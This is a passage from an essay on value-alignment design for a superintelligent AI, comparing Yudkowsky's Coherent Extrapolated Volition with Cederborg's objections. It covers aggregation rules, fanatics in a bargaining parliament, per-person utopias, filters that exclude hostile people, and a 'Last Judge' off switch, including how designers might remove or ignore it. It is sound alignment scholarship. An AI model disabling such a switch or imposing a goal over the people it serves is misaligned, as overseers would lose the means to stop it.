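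Cederborg also insists elsewhere in the essay that a group has no will until somebody chooses a rule for settling its members' disagreements. Different rules produce different wills, so an AI that refuses to follow one of these wills does not wrong anybody who exists. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks protecting Dave would betray humanity. But if a group's will depends on the rule, it is hard to see why a rule under which the group wants Dave left alone must be mistaken. Cederborg can answer that even Dave agrees about what the group wants, and that some cases are clear on any reasonable definition.

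The example also doesn't show that group-based designs are dangerous, because losing the urge to crack one's knuckles is no disaster. Cederborg argues that they are dangerous because if Steve has no influence over what a powerful AI wants for him, he has no reason to expect it to want to help him rather than hurt him. Cederborg compares a group and its members to a man named Gregg and his cells. Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave none of his cells alive, so an AI that does what he wants will kill them all. This shouldn't surprise us, because a person and a cell are different types of thing. Cederborg thinks it also shouldn't surprise us if doing what a group wants is terrible for its members.

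The comparison is weaker than it looks because a group's decision is built from its members' wishes, whereas Gregg's cells have no wishes for him to take into account. Most people also wish strangers at least mildly well. Someone with no influence over what others want for them can still have good reason to expect help, as a patient under anaesthetic can from her surgeon.

Cederborg's best reply is that parliamentary CEV also seemed reasonable for years. This is a strong reason to distrust a group-based design that merely sounds kind. But it doesn't show that every such design would probably be terrible for Steve, because the outcome would depend on the aggregation rule and on what people want after extrapolation.

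### Could the group grant these rights itself?

Nobody in Dave's world cares about autonomy, but most real people do. Many of them would dislike knuckle-cracking but still object to an AI that rewrote a man's personality to stop it. A group of people who care about autonomy might choose to give each person control over preferences about them.

Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV's starting design, but he guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce a successor that had one. He thought that bill of rights might bind all later systems forever, whatever people came to want. A correspondent worried that the majority might not see the need for one. Yudkowsky asked whether he would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share it. The correspondent answered that the minority should have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky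 replied that this would already build a system of individual control into the design.

Cederborg accepts that the two kinds of AI will sometimes do the same thing. If everyone cared only about making cheesecake, an AI that followed the group would behave just like one designed to make cheesecake, though their designs would still differ. In the same way, an AI might leave Dave alone because the group wants it to, but his safety would then depend entirely on what other people happen to want.

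A group can reliably protect its members with rights only if its way of making decisions is already safe enough. In parliamentary CEV, the delegates would have to agree on any rights while the fanatics could still vote for the maximum punishment. The heretics might have to make the same concessions to get their rights that the rights were supposed to prevent. Under majority rule, a united 51% who wanted to hurt the rest could vote against the rights.

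If the designers grant the rights in advance, they avoid this problem but make a moral choice for everyone. They have to decide who counts as an individual, when a preference counts as being about someone, and when concern can override a refusal. Yudkowsky did not trust himself to make this kind of decision.

### A world for each person

The designers could go further and separate people. The *ELYSIUM Proposal*, which appeared on LessWrong in 2024, would use people's extrapolated wishes to give each of them an individual utopia. If nobody could interfere with anyone else's world, a fanatic could fill hers with churches and Steve could fill his with jazz clubs, and they would have little to negotiate about.

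Most people would want company, though. If Anna wants to share her world with Ben and Ben would rather live elsewhere, she can't have the world she wants. The AI could create somebody very like Ben who wants to live with her, but then it would have made a new person to suit her wishes.

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered giving every individual her own wish. He thought this might make sense as a final arrangement but not as a starting design, because it was a "one-way hatch". A collective process can decide to give everyone individual control, but if everyone starts with individual control, no process can later change the rules about how people may affect one another, and the programmers' mistakes become permanent. He said he would have favoured starting with individual control if that had been the only reversible starting point.

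One such mistake could concern infants. If a six-month-old's wishes were extrapolated without anyone else's, they might not lead to an ordinary human adult. Yudkowsky argued that the expectation that she will become one comes from her parents and genes. If an AI gave her a private universe and followed only her own wishes, she might turn into something very strange, and her parents would be unable to intervene. A collective process could decide whether that would be a tragedy, and whether chimpanzees should have worlds of their own. Yudkowsky also doubted that people would want to rule out every effect they have on one another without consent, because that would also rule out much of human life.

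The hatch may not be as one-way as he thought. People with separate worlds could agree to join them and set up common laws. They couldn't bind anyone who refused to join, but protecting such people is the purpose of having separate worlds. A collective process can also be one-way, because if fanatics dominated the vote on a successor AI, or a majority used it to shut everyone else out, the losers might never get another chance to choose individual control. Which starting point is more cautious therefore depends on whether we worry more about being unable to change bad rules or about letting bad people replace good ones.

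Separate worlds would also need limits on what people can do inside them. A fanatic in her own world could create a million heretics and torture them. Keeping her away from Steve would not protect them, and if she made them resemble Steve, he might not feel that she had left him alone. A collective process might not forbid this, since the selfish majority Yudkowsky worried about would vote to allow it.

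The most natural limit on a person's control over the minds she creates is to treat them as people with the same protections as everyone else. She could then create only people who would be glad of the life she gave them, and they could leave if they changed their minds. But she might still design them to be content with cruelty, or bring them up to think they deserved it. The AI would need some standard of a good life that did not depend entirely on their own approval.

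New people would need somewhere to go if they left. If each of them received a new world from the common supply, the fanatic could create a billion loyal followers and claim a billion shares of the universe for her faith. The designers could prevent this by making her provide for the people she creates out of her own share. She would then have a reason to create fewer of them, and she could not use them to take anything from Steve.

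## Excluding fanatics and checking the result before it takes effect

Designers could also leave some people out of the extrapolation, or check the result before the AI acts on it. Arbital describes a procedure that does both. Yudkowsky designed it for the possibility that most people turn out to be selfish, not that a few turn out to be fanatics.

In his scenario, Fred pays for a CEV project, Grace works on it, and Evelyn has decided not to oppose it. They plan to give everyone's wishes equal weight. But suppose that 90% of people still want to be God-Emperors over artificial people after extrapolation, which horrifies Fred, Grace and Evelyn.

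Yudkowsky thinks this would undermine the three people's reasons for sharing control. They could be fair to the 90% only by harming the artificial people. He assumes that the 90% did nothing to support the project or even permit it, so refusing would not betray any supporters. The three also can't defer to the 90% as wiser, because they would still reject the result after reflecting on it as much as anyone could. Even so, he doesn't want the three to simply take over.

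### A yes-or-no vote for the contributors

His procedure has four steps:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth and works out what they would have it do.
2. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They vote yes or no on the first result, and if they vote yes, the AI carries it out.
3. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards any decision process that, given unchecked power, would not bother to extrapolate other people's wishes or care about their welfare. Yudkowsky calls the result the Fallback CEV.
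4. The contributors vote on the Fallback CEV. If they vote yes, the AI carries it out. If they vote no, it shuts down safely, and people think again or follow some other plan that they have agreed on.

In step 1, the AI also deletes any worries the extrapolated people have about the coming vote. Otherwise, fanatics who foresaw it might reduce their demands just enough to keep the contributors from refusing. When the contributors vote, the AI deletes any thought that they might get something better by refusing, so they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow and can't hold out for one they would like more.

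In step 3, the AI may discard only part of a person's weight. For example, if there is a 70% chance that reflection would make Fred kind and a 30% chance that it would make him ruthless, the AI would presumably keep 70% of his weight.

Yudkowsky defends the filter as poetic justice. Suppose Alice, who would ignore everyone else if she had the power, complains that the AI has ignored her. The contributors can reply that they tried including her, that the result was terrible, and that she doesn't object in principle to people acting unilaterally. He considers this the smallest filter that removes people whose reasoning contradicts the purpose of CEV.

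### Which fanatics would the filter catch?

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, fanatics obtain the lesser punishment for all heretics in parliamentary CEV. The contributors are probably nearly all heretics, so they vote against this result. The fanatics can't bargain for their approval, because the contributors can only accept or refuse.

Their willingness to trade doesn't get them past the filter either. If they had unchecked power, they would have no need to compromise and would impose the maximum punishment, so the AI discards them on any sensible reading of step 3.

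It does need a sensible reading. Yudkowsky was thinking of people who don't care how others fare, but a sadist cares a great deal and might even extrapolate his victims' wishes to find out what they dread most. The designers would have to specify that caring about people's welfare means wanting them to do well.

Other fanatics are harder to classify:

| Person | What he or she would do with unchecked power | Does the filter catch this person? |
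|---|---|---|
| Bill, who would give up hurting people if they offered him enough | Hurt them | Yes |
| The Bob who wants only a 100-metre statue on the Moon | Build it and ignore everyone | Yes |
| The Bob who would rather have no AI than a lenient one | Punish heretics and perhaps treat everyone else well | Unclear |
| The woman who thinks severe penance is good for people | Make them suffer for their own good | Unclear |
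| The believer who puts avoiding sacrilege above everything else | Prevent sacrilege, then look after people | Probably not |
| Intef, who insists on rebuilding the older temple | Rebuild it and leave people alone | Probably not |

The third row is awkward because Bob may care about everyone who is not a heretic. A filter that excludes only people who care about nobody else would let through a man who wants to torture a single sect. Excluding anyone who wishes ill to even one person would stop him, but it would also remove people who want a murderer to suffer, and there could be many of them.

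If the AI may make only Pareto improvements, Intef and his rival Ahmose can still cause a deadlock, and the AI might not even reach step 3. If the first result is that the AI does nothing, the contributors may well decide that this isn't too horrible to allow, so the designers would have to treat deadlock as a rejected result.

The contributors might also approve a result that is unfair but not horrible. If the fanatics take half of the future in exchange for leaving everyone else alone, the others could still have wonderful lives with the other half. A vote on whether the result is too horrible therefore protects people from Hell much better than it protects them from having to give the fanatics a large share of the future to avoid it.

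The filter can also remove far more people than necessary. Suppose 800 people among eight billion are hostile, and another 30% are selfish in the way Yudkowsky feared. To exclude the 800, the AI would also exclude about 2.4 billion others. If it then used the same parliament, the most hostile people who had passed the filter would have the same kind of leverage as the 800 had.

The contributors may also be a weak point. Suppose 1,000 engineers have a weight of 1 each, and a fanatical billionaire who paid for everything has a weight of 1,500. He could approve the punishment of heretics on his own. Yudkowsky leaves open how to measure contributions. He mentions what people actually did, what others could reasonably have expected them to do, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. By the last measure, a volunteer who gave all her savings might count for more than the billionaire.

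### A judge who can only stop the AI

Yudkowsky had considered a simpler check in 2004. The programmers would appoint a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and answer 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. On Arbital, he suggests putting a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only the answer.

The explosives are there to keep the programmers from the temptation to override the result. If the ancient Greeks had built a CEV and looked at the result, they might have been horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle and overridden it. But if they had refused on principle to look, they might have missed a mistake that turned their world into paperclips.

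The main argument for a Last Judge is that stopping an AI is a much smaller power than choosing what it does. Yudkowsky thought that programmers who tinker with a running CEV are taking over the world, but that anyone may refuse to be part of it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He added that people who say no before the final launch leave humanity no worse off than before. This isn't quite right if the AI would have cured a fatal disease, or if a more reckless team is about to launch its own. Still, if the programmers accidentally appointed a fanatic, he could only block a good future or approve a Hell that the AI was already going to create.

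Yudkowsky relied partly on this check when a correspondent worried that CEV could coerce individuals. He conceded that CEV could in theory do arbitrarily awful things, but said the Last Judge, or whatever other test the theory required, would have to approve them first.

The Last Judge's job would be difficult because a good future might also look horrifying. Yudkowsky imagines people from the America of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Most abolitionists would have been glad that slavery was gone but disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. A Judge from our time could make the same kind of mistake. A Judge should easily notice the torture of all heretics, but might miss a small group's suffering in a world that was pleasant for everyone else.

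### Can the Last Judge replace a safe design?

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), Cederborg argues that designers would still need to find a sound goal first, because the off switch might not work. Reckless people convinced they have found the right goal might also remove it. Careful people might disable it after it had stopped their AI several times, because they thought it was faulty and feared that a rival team would launch something worse. They could make this mistake even if the switch had worked perfectly each time, since nobody knew what was wrong with the goal.

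He also gives a more elaborate example, in which the judge is an extrapolated version of Steve. Suppose the designers make a subtle mistake about what a human mind is, so the AI extrapolates something that resembles Steve but isn't human. This being understands the mistake and sees that the AI's goal is bad. But because it isn't human, it feels deeply uncomfortable about interfering with anything humans started, so it approves the launch. The AI has no reason to object, because the mistaken definitions are part of what determines its goal. The real Steve doesn't object either, because he never understood what was wrong.

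The designers could require the judge to approve of how the AI extrapolated him. Cederborg replies that this would favour someone like Dave, who approves of an extrapolation if and only if it produces Dave. It could also rule out the most useful judges. If the same hidden mistake affects both the judge and the AI's goal, a judge who notices it will disapprove of his own extrapolation and fail the test.

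This is a good objection to relying on extrapolated judges, including the contributors in Yudkowsky's later procedure. It is weaker against the Last Judge of 2004, a living person who looks at the outcome rather than the design. Steve can see that people are on fire without understanding how delegates bargain. But a living judge may misunderstand a future that would be clear to an extrapolated one. Cederborg's more ordinary worries, about switches that people remove or ignore, apply to both kinds of judge.

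He doesn't oppose having an off switch. He compares it to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver thinks it makes crashes harmless. By stopping one faulty AI after another, a judge might help the designers build one that works exactly as intended but has a terrible goal. If the judge then failed to stop it, people might have been better off with an early failure. *A short summary of what I have been posting about* (2024) adds that designers could attach a Last Judge to many different AIs, so the idea doesn't help them much in deciding which goal to give an AI.

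### When stopping becomes steering

A judge who keeps rejecting results until he gets one he likes is choosing the result. Yudkowsky compared this to gerrymandering and proposed a limit of about three tries. Choosing one of *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits, so three tries give the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Picking the one they liked from sixteen designs would give them 4 bits. He thought the programmers should rethink their whole strategy after the first failure, and that if they needed more than three tries, they would be incompetent even if they saved humanity.

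He allowed an exception for a search only for a design under which people's wishes cohere. The programmers could try only a very few options, would have to accept the first adequate one, and would still need a Last Judge to check the answer.

Even a few tries can matter a lot if small changes to the design lead to very different futures. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg adds a second, slightly larger group of fanatics to his parliament. One of their holy laws forbids them to negotiate with heretics, and another requires them to do whatever it takes to have their children raised in the right religion. If the AI extrapolates them into people who negotiate, it organises the universe according to their religion, but if they refuse, it follows the first group's religion instead. The heretics suffer either way, but programmers who preferred one of the religions could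 make it prevail by adjusting a single detail.

Yudkowsky's suggestions for a second try include extrapolating the values of an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. This would exclude nearly all of humanity rather than a few fanatics. But he suggested it only for programmers who had first made an honest attempt to include everyone.

### Leaving fanatics out from the start

The reader who guessed in 2026 that nobody's extrapolated values are fanatical also asked why designers shouldn't just exclude fanatics. The reader accepted that excluding people usually makes it harder to agree on a goal for an AI and might lead to a catastrophic war, but thought excluding fanatics seemed fine because they are so unpopular.

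This is plausible for 800 people who want to torture everyone else, since hardly anyone would go to war for them. It is less plausible if the designers define fanatics more broadly. In the survey about creating hell, a sizeable minority in every country held views that many designers would call fanatical. People who agree that fanatics should have no say may also disagree about who the fanatics are.

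Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the starting design. If programmers may decide whose wishes count, everyone has a reason to become one or to stop them. Yudkowsky would listen to advice about what to do with an AI only after deleting the adviser's own name from it. He imagines a man named Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Deleting Dennis's name would stop him from proposing himself, and nobody else has a reason to propose him.

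He makes a similar argument about a group of al-Qaeda programmers who want to destroy Israel and the United States. They are clever enough to build a superintelligence that does what they intend, and cautious enough to worry about ruining the future of Islam. One of them suggests that they work out what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence, and then follow it themselves, because they might be making mistakes as serious as his.

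Another programmer proposes telling Yudkowsky to implement the Qur'an, but he would never do it. They need advice that he might accept because he would want them to follow it too. They can't persuade him to extrapolate only Muslims, so he thinks they would tell him to include the whole world. They might hope that everyone would see the truth of Islam after enough reflection.

"Leave out the fanatics" is bad advice by this test. The al-Qaeda programmers consider themselves nice people and think the wicked people live in America, so they would follow the advice by leaving out Americans. Yudkowsky also opposed the milder idea of giving more weight to wise and kind people. He argued that programmers who define wisdom and kindness for the AI are taking over the world by proxy. He added that even the best people may not be good enough without further extrapolation, and if the AI has to extrapolate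 them anyway, it might as well extrapolate everyone.

### A narrower rule

Some rules might still pass the test. Suppose the designers announce in advance that the AI will leave out anyone who, after extrapolation, would use unchecked power to torture people. The rule mentions no creed and applies to the designers too, so the al-Qaeda programmers and the atheist could recommend it to each other.

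The rule would give people less to fight about, because most would expect to pass. Arbital similarly argues that CEV in general is easier to agree on before anyone knows what the answer will be. But people could still fight over the definitions. For instance, if "people" included pigs, the rule might exclude everyone who would keep factory farms running.

The rule would not use up one of the designers' three tries, because they would state it before seeing any results. But they would have to be honest about how they chose it. If they predicted the effects of sixteen wordings and announced the one that led to the future they liked best, they would have used 4 bits of influence before the AI started.

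A rule that mentions no creed can still exclude the followers of one creed more often than others. Bob, who wants heretics punished, would fail the test, and he may know it. The argument from poetic justice works against Alice, who thinks power entitles her to ignore other people, but not against Bob. He thinks heretics deserve punishment whoever is in power, so he can consistently say that the designers are wrong to exclude him.

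The designers would have to answer that they won't help anyone torture people. Yudkowsky similarly said in 2004 that he would decline to help with some things even if people coherently wanted them, and he thought a CEV shouldn't help with them either. This position is reasonable, but it is a moral judgment that the designers would be building in for everyone. They could make Bob's exclusion less harsh by continuing to protect his welfare after taking away his vote, or by ignoring only his wish to punish heretics and counting everything else he wants.

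Bob will never agree to the rule, so the designers can't wait for unanimous consent. If they mainly want to prevent a war, they need the agreement of people who could stop the project or build a rival AI. A reader of the Arbital page noted that even equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, and thought it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. By that reasoning, the designers could exclude 800 powerless fanatics but would have to include one who commanded a nuclear arsenal.

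Yudkowsky wanted to include people regardless of their power. He included young children and uncontacted tribes, who cannot oppose the project, partly because ignoring them would be unkind and partly because their relatives might take offence. Excluding fanatics might also offend their relatives, even those who would be relieved to see them outvoted.
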